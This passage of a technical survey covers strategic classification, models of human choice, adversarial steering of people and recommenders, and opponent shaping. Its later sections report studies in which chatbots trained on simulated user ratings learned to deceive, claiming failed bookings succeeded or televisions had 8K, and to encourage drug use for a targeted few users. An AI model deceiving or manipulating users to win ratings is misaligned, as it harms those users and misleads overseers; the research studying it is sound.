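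The second part is difficult to use because the best response jumps. Let t be the threshold, so that the classifier's output depends on x′ − t. An applicant who does just enough to pass ends up at x′ = t. The direct derivative of x′ − t with respect to t is −1, but the applicant follows the threshold, so the indirect derivative is +1 and the two cancel. A higher threshold helps by making some applicants give up, but they do so suddenly, when passing is no longer worth it, and a pathwise gradient misses such jumps, as it did for the ball thrown at a wall.

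Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, smooth out the jump. In the person's decision problem, they replace the step from rejection to acceptance with an S-shaped curve:

σ(s) = ½√((s/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½√((s/τ − 1)² + 1)

Here, s is the classifier's raw score and τ controls the steepness. The first part of the formula curves upwards and the second curves downwards. The program replaces the first part with its tangent line at the current guess. If the cost function is convex, the resulting problem is concave, so a standard solver can find its maximum. The program then repeats this from the new solution, usually no more than five times. A differentiable solver computes how the final solution changes with the weights.

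This response layer can be part of a larger network, as long as the raw score is linear in whatever people can change. For example, Levanon and Rosenfeld trained a recurrent network on companies' financial histories, where each company could change only its latest figures. Their network was about 15 percentage points more accurate than one trained as if companies didn't respond.

They also used a dataset with equal numbers of spammers and ordinary users. A standard classifier was 81% accurate on the original data but about 54% accurate once simulated users responded to it. Training through the response layer brought accuracy back to about 80% under most of the cost functions they tried.

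For linear classifiers, the program can avoid computing the response at all. Such classifiers often use the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y(w·x)}, which penalizes wrong answers and also correct answers with too small a margin. The label y is +1 or −1. The obvious adaptation is to replace x with Δ(x), but everyone who pays to pass lands exactly on the boundary, with a margin of zero. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, propose a strategic hinge loss instead:

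max{0, 1 − y(w·x + 2‖w‖)}

This version assumes that the cost of a change equals the distance moved, so people will move up to 2 units. This can raise their score by at most 2‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The loss uses people's original features, and the derivative of 2‖w‖ accounts for how the weights affect the amount people can raise their scores.

In the one-score example, the limit is 1 point, so the strategic hinge uses x − t + 1, while the obvious adaptation uses x′ − t.

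| Threshold | Applicants misclassified | Hinge loss on changed scores | Strategic hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| 5.5 | 5% | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0% | 0.150 | 0.100 |

The ordinary hinge loss is constant throughout this range, so even an exact gradient would not move training toward 6, where the strategic hinge has its minimum. In Levanon and Rosenfeld's simulations, the strategic hinge needed less data to reach high accuracy, and on a harder problem the obvious adaptation never reached the best solution.

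Neural networks have no such formula. Geary and colleagues therefore treat the response as a search for the cheapest features z that the classifier accepts. If h(z) is the network's raw score and γ is a small positive margin, the search minimizes c(x, z) subject to h(z) ≥ γ and c(x, z) ≤ 2. They combine the cost and both conditions in one expression, called a Lagrangian:

c(x, z) − λ(h(z) − γ) + μ(c(x, z) − 2)

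The nonnegative multipliers λ and μ penalize breaking the conditions. The program adjusts z to lower the expression and the multipliers to raise it. If the classifier doesn't accept the result, or the change costs too much, the program models the person as making no change.

Backpropagating through every step of this search would be expensive. Implicit differentiation uses only the equations that hold at the solution. Write them as F(v, θ) = 0, where v contains z, λ and μ. They must still hold after a small change in θ, so

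∂v/∂θ = −(∂F/∂v)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

In the one-score example, the equation is x′ − t = 0, so the slope of x′ with respect to t is 1. For a network, the program approximates the inverse matrix with the first few terms of a series. Geary and colleagues also sharply limit the number of search steps during training, so the solution the program differentiates is only approximate.

### Does the indirect derivative help?

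Geary and colleagues tested this on nine datasets, using networks with two hidden layers. The table gives accuracy after simulated people respond to the finished classifier. The last two columns use the same Lagrangian response model and differ only in whether training includes the indirect derivative.

| Dataset | Response ignored | Direct derivative only | Direct and indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
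| Bank customer churn | 80.75% | 81.30% | 85.50% |
| Credit card default | 81.55% | 82.23% | 82.53% |
| Employee | 74.87% | 76.80% | 76.91% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.20% | 60.81% | 64.19% |
| Houses | 93.31% | 95.13% | 96.00% |
| HR Analytics | 78.84% | 78.71% | 78.21% |
| Mobile | 62.18% | 85.96% | 64.46% |
| Statlog | 71.00% | 69.50% | 71.00% |
| Water quality | 60.11% | 58.29% | 62.30% |

The full gradient was more accurate than the direct derivative on seven of the nine datasets, though according to the paper's summary it "consistently achieves higher strategic accuracy" than the other methods. Its median gain over the direct derivative across all nine was 0.87 percentage points, but it lost by 21.5 points on the mobile dataset, which made its average accuracy 0.85 points lower. On HR Analytics it had the lowest accuracy of the four methods compared, including an older one based on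 a cruder response model.

Several of the differences are also small. The 95% confidence intervals for the two methods don't overlap on only four datasets. The full gradient did better on three of these (bank churn, Give Me Some Credit and houses) and worse on the fourth, mobile. The intervals reflect the limited number of test examples but not the variation between training runs. The results suggest that the indirect derivative often helps a little, sometimes helps by several points and can fail badly.

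The one-score example suggests a possible reason for the failure, although nobody has tested it. People who successfully game the classifier land on its boundary, where the direct and indirect derivatives cancel if the response is exact. The full gradient then comes only from everyone else. The direct derivative alone still pushes the network to reject unqualified people at the places they moved to, which may sometimes reshape the boundary usefully. Stopping the search early could also make the indirect derivative inaccurate.

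### What the qualified pay

A classifier that anticipates gaming can make it harder for qualified people to be accepted. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost to qualified people of being accepted. In the one-score example, this burden is zero at a threshold of 5. At a threshold of 6, a fifth of qualified applicants have to buy an average of half a point each, so the burden is 0.1 points per qualified applicant.

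Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for a broad class of cost functions, in which improving one's apparent prospects takes effort and worsening them takes none. Any classifier is then equivalent to a threshold on the probability of being qualified. When nobody responds to the classifier, the most accurate threshold is one half. Once people do respond, a classifier can be more accurate than that one only if its threshold is higher, which raises the burden.

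They argue that institutions should usually choose something between the two extremes. In the example, retraining stops at a threshold of 5.5, where the burden is 0.025 points, a quarter of its level at 6. A threshold of 5.9 would misclassify only 1% of applicants but reduce the burden by 19% compared with 6.

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) build this choice into training by adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty can apply to the social burden, to low average utility (the benefit of a decision minus the cost of any changes), or to leaving rejected people with no affordable way to be accepted. In tests on credit data, mild penalties improved all three measures with little or no loss of accuracy. They explain that classifiers with similar accuracy can treat people very differently, so the institution can choose among them.

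The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose one group's scores have the same distribution as everyone else's, but each extra point costs its members 4 instead of 2. They will then raise their scores by at most half a point, so at a threshold of 6 the classifier rejects qualified members scoring between 5 and 5.5, who make up a tenth of the group's qualified applicants. Milli and colleagues show more generally that if one group's costs are κ times a second group's, the gap in burden is κ − 1 times the second group's burden. Raising the threshold therefore widens the gap or leaves it unchanged.

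Groups can also start from different scores. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Milli and colleagues assumed that each extra point takes the same effort to gain, and found that under this assumption the gap in burden between the two groups grew as the threshold rose.

### When people really improve

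In the models so far, changing a person's features does not change their label. But a student who takes a course to impress a university may also become better qualified to study there. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) model responses that can change the label as well. They estimate η(x), the probability that someone with features x is qualified, and assume that the same function still applies after people change their features.

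Suppose a change raises an applicant's probability of repaying from 40% to 70%. Of every 100 such applicants, 60 would originally have defaulted, and 30 of those would now repay. The improvement probability for someone who would have defaulted is therefore

(0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5

The training loss counts this person as half qualified and half unqualified, and uses a version of the strategic hinge to predict who will be accepted. Backpropagation goes through both the change in features and the estimated change in the label, so training can lower the loss by getting people to become qualified, a kind of steering that many institutions would welcome.

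With a single score, the most accurate threshold under this model lies between the ordinary threshold and the one designed to stop gaming. But equally accurate thresholds can lead different numbers of people to improve. If bought points in the earlier example were real improvements, every threshold from 5 to 6 would classify everyone correctly. At 5, the applicants between 4 and 5 would become qualified. At 6, none of them would try, and people who were already qualified would buy points they didn't need.

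The experiments show a similar pattern. This table gives the number of unqualified people in the test data who became qualified after responding to each classifier.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Trained against gaming | Trained for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 153 | 128 | 104 |
| HELOC | 35 | 17 | 47 |
| Law School | 31 | 9 | 41 |
| ACS Income | 1,330 | 725 | 2,310 |
| Synthetic | 148 | 35 | 192 |

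The classifier trained against gaming led to fewer improvements than the ordinary classifier on every dataset. On every dataset except Adult, the classifier trained for improvement led to the most improvements and had the lowest error of the three. On Adult, its error was 15.8%, compared with 15.5% for the classifier trained against gaming.

When η is too hard to estimate, Shrivastava and colleagues recommend the best classifier against gaming, because they prove that under their assumptions its error is no higher than that of the best ordinary classifier. The guarantee covers only error, and the table suggests that fewer people could improve if this advice is followed. The guarantee is also for ideal classifiers and may not hold for trained ones. On Law School, the classifier trained against gaming had an error of 30%, compared with 5% for the ordinary one.

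These improvements are simulated using an η estimated from people who had not responded to the classifier. If children from homes with more books do better at school, a model fitted to that pattern would count adding books that nobody reads as a real improvement. Shrivastava and colleagues leave causal models that separate gaming from improvement to future work.

People may also want the classifier to be right. Someone using a recommendation system benefits from accurate predictions about their tastes, so they have a reason to change their profile to improve those predictions. Levanon and Rosenfeld's 2022 paper simulated this with real ratings of coats. When users adjusted their profiles based on 24 earlier experiences, a classifier trained to anticipate the changes was up to 6.4% more accurate than one trained with the standard hinge loss.

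### The assumed cost

All these gradients depend on a cost function that somebody has to choose. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for separable costs, which have the form max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}, and proved that for general costs even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard. But *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that under a separable cost, moving between any two feature vectors has zero cost in at least one direction. That may be realistic for getting rid of books, but probably not for swapping good grades for good references or the reverse.

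Hardt and colleagues found that their algorithm could still beat a standard classifier on the spam data when the cost function was somewhat wrong. In Levanon and Rosenfeld's 2021 reproduction, however, its accuracy was about 69% when the assumed cost function almost exactly matched the true one, and quickly fell to 50%, no better than guessing, as the two diverged.

Their own method was also sensitive to errors in the assumed response. In one synthetic test, accuracy was 74% when the assumed cost of changes was four times the true cost, compared with nearly 100% when the program used the true cost. Training for the worst case over a range of possible costs raised accuracy to 91%, but the range had to include the true cost.

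In another test, simulated people could move only along a curve, but the program modeled them as moving freely. The resulting classifier was 52% accurate, compared with 89% for one trained as if nobody would move, so, as in the rating agency example, a wrong response model was worse than none. When the program first learned the shape of the curve from data, accuracy rose to 98%.

An institution may even be able to change how easily people can respond to its classifier. A bank that issues credit cards, for example, has some control over how easily applicants can change the number of cards they hold. When Levanon and Rosenfeld let the program adjust the cost function, which represents this difficulty, along with the classifier, accuracy on another synthetic problem rose from 72% to 97%. The gradient then also passes through the cost function, so training can steer people by changing how hard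 each response is for them.

The assumption that people respond at all matters too. In *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) trained networks on the Give Me Some Credit data with and without their response model.

| Training | Accuracy if nobody responds | Accuracy if people respond as modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Response ignored | 73.6% | 50.0% |
| Response included | 62.5% | 54.3% |

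Classifiers trained to expect gaming scored about 4 points higher when people gamed them and about 11 points lower when people didn't. Geary and colleagues add that robust classifiers can wrongly reject people who would otherwise have had no reason to game them. Those people must then either game the classifier or accept the wrong decision.

### How people actually respond

The best-response model also assumes that people know the classifier and calculate perfectly. Milli and colleagues doubt that they do, especially at first. They cite self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. If knowledge spreads slowly, an institution could raise its threshold gradually instead of imposing the full burden at once.

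Hiding the classifier is not a reliable solution. Hardt and colleagues note that details can leak and that outsiders can often infer the rules from past decisions. Secrecy also makes people's responses harder to model. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) describe earlier work on people who guess the rules from a few examples. If the institution doesn't know which examples they have seen, its errors in predicting their responses can grow large enough to make learning fail completely.

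Even people who know the rules often respond badly. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people to advise a relative applying to college. Participants had ten hours to divide between two or four parts of the application, such as the résumé and the interview. A bar chart showed exactly how much weight an AI system gave each part. Additional hours on the same part eventually brought smaller gains.

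| Task | Participants | Found the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the weights were unequal, most participants spread their time too evenly. In the four-part version, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the interview, but participants spent about four on average. Eighteen of the 24 spent time on a LinkedIn profile, which the best plan left out. Some of the others made the opposite mistake and spent all their time on the most important part.

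These mistakes don't necessarily help the institution. If an applicant with a score of 5.3 faces a threshold of 6 but raises the score only to 5.9, the applicant is rejected despite the effort, and the institution loses a qualified applicant. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that an institution can do better or worse with biased applicants than with perfectly rational ones, depending on whether the mistakes mainly exclude unqualified or qualified people. It can do worse even if it knows about the bias and adjusts its classifier for it.

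The study is small, and its participants had no college place of their own at stake. Someone applying for a mortgage might try harder or pay for advice. But participants were shown the true weights, which favours the standard model, and most still missed the best response when the weights were unequal. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) replaces the rational applicant with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities and weigh losses against gains. Training through that model changes the influence term, because the gradient reflects people's typical mistakes as well as their incentives.

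## Learned models of users and human choices

Strategic classification derives people's responses from an assumed cost function. A developer can instead record what people do and train a network to predict it. Another program then learns what to show or tell people by practising on the network. The network may predict people's behaviour wrongly, so that what works on it doesn't work on them. Even if the network is accurate, the program may learn to raise its score at people's expense.

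### Fitting the model

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, modelled people who make a series of choices and see after each one whether it earned a reward. Their model is a recurrent neural network, which carries a short list of numbers from trial to trial as a summary of what the person has done and seen. On each trial t it gives a probability π to every available action. Training minimizes

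L(Θ) = −Σ log π(aₜ)

where aₜ is the action the person took and Θ stands for the weights. If the network gave that action a probability of 80%, the trial adds 0.22 to the loss. If it gave 20%, the trial adds 1.61. The recorded choices are fixed labels, so nothing in this stage rewards steering.

A recommender's logs contain the items people chose but not the interests behind those choices. *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) describes a recommender simulator from Google that treats these interests as hidden variables. The program samples interests that could explain a user's choices, computes the joint probability of the interests and choices, and follows the gradient of that probability to improve the user model. In a test on artificial users, it recovered the parameters that had generated the data.

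RecSim NG is differentiable, so a developer could backpropagate from the user's reaction to the recommender. The paper's worked example instead trains the recommender with REINFORCE and puts a stop-gradient around each user's total engagement. REINFORCE uses the engagement only as a weight, so this stop-gradient leaves the influence term in place, unlike the one in the newspaper example. A stop-gradient in the code therefore doesn't prove that the incentive to steer is gone.

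The simulated users in this example can certainly be steered. After a user with interests S consumes an item with features F and quality q, the interests become

S + λq(F − S) + noise

where λ sets how impressionable the user is. Good items draw the user's interests towards them, and bad ones push the interests away. Some topics have better items, which hold attention longer, so the recommender can gain by leading users towards those topics even if they care less about them at first. Mladenov and colleagues report that engagement rose with training. They have no separate measure of whether the users were better off.

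Another example in the same paper does measure users' benefit. Content providers who attract little attention produce less, so a recommender that always shows the best current match gradually narrows the supply. A hand-written rule that promotes neglected providers raised users' average utility over 300 periods from 130.77 to 161.34. Stronger promotion reduced utility again, because users received items too far from their interests.

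### A test on living neurons

A gradient through a learned model is useful only if it approximates the real system's gradient. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, tested this on neurons in macaque V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* describes the recordings as covering three monkeys and 640 grey-scale pictures of objects on random backgrounds. For each recording site, the researchers built a model that uses the internal activity of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to predict how strongly the site fires.

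They then held the model fixed and changed the image. Backpropagation computed how each pixel affected the predicted firing, and the program adjusted the pixels to increase it. This method used a pathwise gradient to optimize an image instead of a network's weights. The researchers then showed the monkeys the finished images and recorded the actual neurons.

The images pushed the targeted sites beyond their naturally occurring firing levels. The method also gave the researchers a degree of independent control over whole populations of sites, which they call unprecedented but "not yet perfect". Because they measured the neurons' actual firing, an image that only exploited an error in the model would have failed the test. The images were artificial patterns unlike photographs of everyday scenes, so the model's slopes remained useful somewhat outside familiar data.

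*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) synthesized images that differ from a neuron's most exciting image but should excite it almost as much. As a control, it also changed the most exciting image in random directions. The random versions drove the neurons only 55% as strongly as the synthesized ones, even though the random changes were smaller, so the direction of the change mattered.

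A search for images can also work without a model of the neuron. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (2026), a search program proposed images, showed them to macaques and used the recorded firing rates as scores for choosing the next batch. This method requires showing every candidate image to a live animal, which is feasible because each takes only a quarter of a second.

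### Steering people's choices

People, unlike neurons, have interests that can be served or harmed. Dezfouli and colleagues froze their model of human choice and trained a second program, the adversary, to steer it. Although the model was differentiable, the adversary received no gradient through it and learned by trial and error from sampled interactions. The researchers then tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

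In one task, people chose 100 times between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary decided in advance which square would earn a reward on each trial. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but its goal was to make people prefer one of them, the target. It learned to place rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unseen. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time. The model, fitted to 484 earlier participants, had predicted 76.4%.

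The adversary's strategy depended heavily on the model it was trained against. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, got that algorithm to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the network model of humans to choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained against the human model did similarly poorly against Q-learning, at 55.2%.

In a second task, which tested attention, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and received no information about the individual. It put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people make mistakes more often, and raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 trials.

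The third task best shows whose interests the steering serves, because Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries with different goals. In each of ten rounds, a person receives 20 units and can invest any part of them. The investment triples and goes to the adversary, which decides how much to return. One adversary maximized its own earnings. It repaid generously early on to win trust, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The other minimized the gap between the two players' total earnings. With real participants, who earned a cent per unit, the selfish adversary earned more than one that repaid at random, and the fair adversary left a smaller gap than the random one did.

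Even the fair adversary's score doesn't measure how much the person benefits. It is the same whether both players end the round with 15 units or with 30. They end with 15 if the person invests 5 units and gets nothing back, and with 30 if the person invests all 20 and gets back half of the resulting 60.

The same approach can use simpler models of people. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) found that designing rewards with a quantitative model of choice was the most successful way to shape behaviour in its task.

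Gradients did pass through the model of people in work by Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They studied people who receive a recommendation from an AI system, along with an explanation that lists how much each feature contributed. In one task, people judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. A small network H learned to predict the person's decision from the case x, the recommendation m and the explanation e. The program then repeatedly adjusted the explanation:

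e ← e − η ∇ₑ ℓ(H(x, m, e), target)

Here η is the step size, and the loss ℓ is low when the model predicts that the person will make the target decision. The altered explanation also had to support the AI's actual recommendation. In the paper, this condition is a penalty that jumps from 0 to 1. A penalty of that form has no useful slope, so it couldn't guide the gradient steps.

They tried two kinds of target in four tasks, with almost 1,200 participants in the evaluation. The adversarial target favoured one group over another, for example by labelling every man a high earner and every woman a low earner. The benign target was the answer from a method that combines people's independent judgements with the AI's and is usually more accurate than either. They measured the difference in error rates between groups for the adversarial target and accuracy for the benign one.

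| Task | Accuracy of the model of people | Adversarial explanations | Benign explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 74% | Less fair | More accurate |
| Reoffending | 79% | Less fair | More accurate |
| Biased text | 65% | Less fair | More accurate |
| Toxic text | 76% | Weak evidence of less fair | No clear change |

The comparisons are with SHAP and LIME, two standard explanation methods. Each fairness result is based on either false positives or false negatives, and the measure that changed varied by task. But a model that correctly predicted only 65% of decisions in the biased-text task was still accurate enough to steer people in both directions.

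Participants rated the altered explanations as just as transparent and useful as the ordinary ones, even though the program had built them from random starting values without access to the AI system they supposedly explained. The benign versions led people to better answers by giving them a false account of how the AI had reached its recommendation. That helps people who want a correct decision, but not those who want to understand the AI.

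### Recommenders that change what people want

A recommender can raise engagement by finding items people like or by changing what they like, and the usual engagement score doesn't show which happened. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to separate the two with a learned user model.

Their model is a transformer that reads a user's past recommendations and choices and outputs probabilities for the user's next preferences, u. A second formula, which the researchers supply, gives the chance of choosing item x from a list s for any given preferences. Combining them gives

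P(x | s, history) = Σ P(x | u, s) P(u | history)

where the sum runs over possible preferences. Training compares this with the recorded choice. The transformer therefore learns about preferences without ever observing them, provided the formula for choices is roughly right. To predict the effect of a new recommender, the program lets it recommend items to the model, samples the model's choices, adds them to the history and repeats.

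They define engagement as the match between an item and the user's preferences, and calculate it for three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, the ones the user started with, and the ones the user would have developed if recommendations had been random, which they call natural preferences. Suppose preferences and items are directions on a circle, and a match is the cosine of the angle between them. A recommender that moves a user from 130° to 270° and then shows items at 270° scores 1 on current preferences, but −0.77 on the original ones. The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of all three measures, so making this change lowers its total score.

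The recommender was trained with PPO inside the user model, so no gradient passed through that model. The user model was fitted to 7,500 recorded sequences of ten choices. All the sequences came from artificial users, so the model's estimates could be compared with the users' true preferences, which is impossible with real people.

| Recommender, and how the researchers evaluated it | Current preferences | Original preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
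|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, true values | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| No penalty, user model's estimate | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 | 7.17 |
| With penalty, true values | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |
| With penalty, user model's estimate | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 15.15 |

The penalty reduced engagement by 14% and removed most of the harmful shift. The user model also ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it greatly overestimated the unpenalized one, which shifted preferences more. It estimated that users would have liked that recommender's items under their natural preferences, when they would have disliked them. Its estimates for the penalized recommender were much more accurate. A developer who used such a model to check for manipulation would therefore get the least reliable estimates for the recommenders that shift preferences most.

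The artificial world also rewarded manipulation by design, because users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which produced more engagement. A recommender that optimized only the next choice shifted preferences too, though less. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their baselines are crude. A penalty based only on original preferences would count learning to enjoy jazz as damage, and a baseline built from random recommendations doesn't reflect how anyone's tastes naturally develop. They describe the baselines as shifts they are willing to trust, and think anything far from them deserves a closer look.

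### Language models trained on simulated users

A language model can simulate the user in place of a purpose-built model of choices. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot already trained for safety, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the chatbot, and training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The chatbot learned from these sampled conversations, and no gradient passed through the simulated users.

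Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement. The researchers measured harm separately from the ratings and found that the two rose together. They had another language model judge how harmful the replies were, and in some settings they also counted how often the simulated user went on to do something harmful.

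In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users give good ratings for harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. If a liked reply scores +1 and a disliked one −1, giving everyone sound advice averages 0.96, while encouraging the 2% and giving everyone else sound advice averages 1. The overall gain is tiny, but in a conversation with one of the 2%, the harmful reply scores two points more than sound advice, however rare such users are.

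Standard tests for flattery and toxicity barely detected the change, and they detected none when 2% of users were affected. Adding ordinary safety data to the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

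Williams and colleagues concede that some of the artificial users' reactions were unrealistic. In one setting, for example, users who took up a harmful habit always enjoyed it at first. The researchers saw the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and they expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether behaviour learned from simulated users also works on people. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, chose a product and gave a preference between two conversations. As in the previous study, all the training used sampled conversations.

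They measured the shopper's benefit separately from the rating. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so a $1,000 television scores 0.8 if another suitable one costs $800. When the shopper gave its rating right after the conversation, training raised the rating but lowered the benefit to below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

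In hindsight simulation, the method they propose, the shopper judges the conversation only after a world model has simulated what follows the shopper's choice, such as the television arriving without 8K resolution. A false claim can still affect the purchase, so the influence term for the decision remains, but the claim can't change the simulated television. The term now rewards advice that leads to good purchases, and the chatbot no longer gains from raising expectations that the product won't meet. This works even if the chatbot's own model simulates the outcome, provided the simulation doesn't take the conversation as input. Otherwise a confident false claim could make the simulated television better.

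Two hundred people, each assigned a requirement, then shopped with the finished chatbots. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
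| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The misleading habits learned from a simulated shopper carried over to these people, whom neither chatbot had trained on. A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

Hindsight in this form covers only the choice a person made. In the study, people who bought nothing received no further information before giving their second rating. A chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase, as the booking assistant learned to do, could therefore still get a good rating. Liang and colleagues also trained a version in which the simulated shopper saw full information about the outcome. Ratings then matched the shopper's benefit more closely, but outside a simulation, shoppers rarely find out what a television they rejected would have been like.

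## Learners that differentiate through another learner's updates

The programs in the last section learned to steer a fixed model of people. When two programs learn by playing each other, each one's behaviour also affects what the other learns. If one shop's pricing program matches every price cut by a rival, the rival's program learns that cuts aren't profitable.

An ordinary learner treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings, so its gradient contains only the direct term. Opponent shaping adds an influence term that runs through the other player's next weight update. Researchers use the word "opponent" even when the players' interests largely agree.

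### One step of another player's learning

Suppose player 1 chooses a number x and player 2 chooses a number y. Their payoffs are

V₁ = −x²/2 + y

V₂ = −(y − x)²/2

Player 1 wants y to be high but pays for moving x away from zero. Player 2 only wants to match x. Both maximize their payoffs, so they add gradients to their choices instead of subtracting them. With a step size of 0.5, player 2's next update is

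Δy = 0.5(x − y)

If player 1 treats y as fixed, the slope of its payoff is −x, so player 1 settles at x = 0. Player 2 follows, and player 1's payoff is 0.

Player 1 can instead calculate its payoff after player 2's next update:

V₁(x, y + Δy) = −x²/2 + 0.5y + 0.5x

The slope is now −x + 0.5, so player 1 settles at x = 0.5. Player 2 gradually moves to 0.5 as well, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0.375. Player 1 could do better still, because raising x by 1 eventually raises y by 1, but the slope includes only the 0.5 increase from a single update.

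| Updates that player 1 anticipates | x | Player 1's settled payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.469 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.492 |
| The full response | 1 | 0.5 |

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned this idea into a general method, LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the players' weights and η the step size that player 1 expects player 2 to use. For a small update Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, player 1's payoff afterwards is approximately

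V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁

Differentiating this with respect to θ₁ gives three terms:

∇₁V₁ + (∇₁∇₂V₁) Δθ₂ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁

An ordinary learner uses only the direct term, ∇₁V₁. The middle term adjusts the direct term for where player 2 is about to move, though the original version of LOLA omits this adjustment. The last term, the influence term, contains two factors. The mixed second derivative, ∇₁∇₂V₂, measures how a change in player 1's weights alters the direction in which player 2 learns, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much player 1 gains from a move in that direction. In the matching game both factors equal 1, so the influence term is η, or 0.5.

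*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) describes LookAhead, the method that results from putting a stop-gradient around Δθ₂. A learner using LookAhead predicts the other player's update but doesn't try to change it. In the matching game, this takes player 1 back to x = 0.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA mainly on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players lose 1 point if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Compared with defecting, cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

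A simplified version of the game shows the effect of the influence term. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability p if player 2 has just cooperated, and with probability q if player 2 has just defected. Player 2 cooperates with the same probability c in every round. Each round's payoffs count 96% as much as the previous round's, as in the paper's experiments. Cooperating one extra time lowers player 2's payoff by 1 in that round and raises its discounted payoff from the next round by 2 × 0.96 × (p − q). Player 2 therefore learns to cooperate only if p − q is greater than about 0.52.

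Let p, q and c all start at 0.5, and let η be 1. The direct term is −0.48 for both p and q, because player 1 saves money by cooperating less. The mixed second derivative is +1.92 for p and −1.92 for q. Player 2's cooperation is worth 2 to player 1, so the influence term is +3.84 for p and −3.84 for q. Adding the direct term gives +3.36 for p and −4.32 for q. Player 1 learns to reward cooperation and punish defection, as in tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

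In the experiments, each player had five adjustable probabilities, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The table shows averages over 50 training runs.

| Both players use | Gradients | Average payoff per round | Chance of tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | Exact | −1.98 | 21% |
| LOLA | Exact | −1.06 | 81% |
| Ordinary learning | Sampled | −1.98 | 20% |
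| LOLA | Sampled | −1.17 | 66% |

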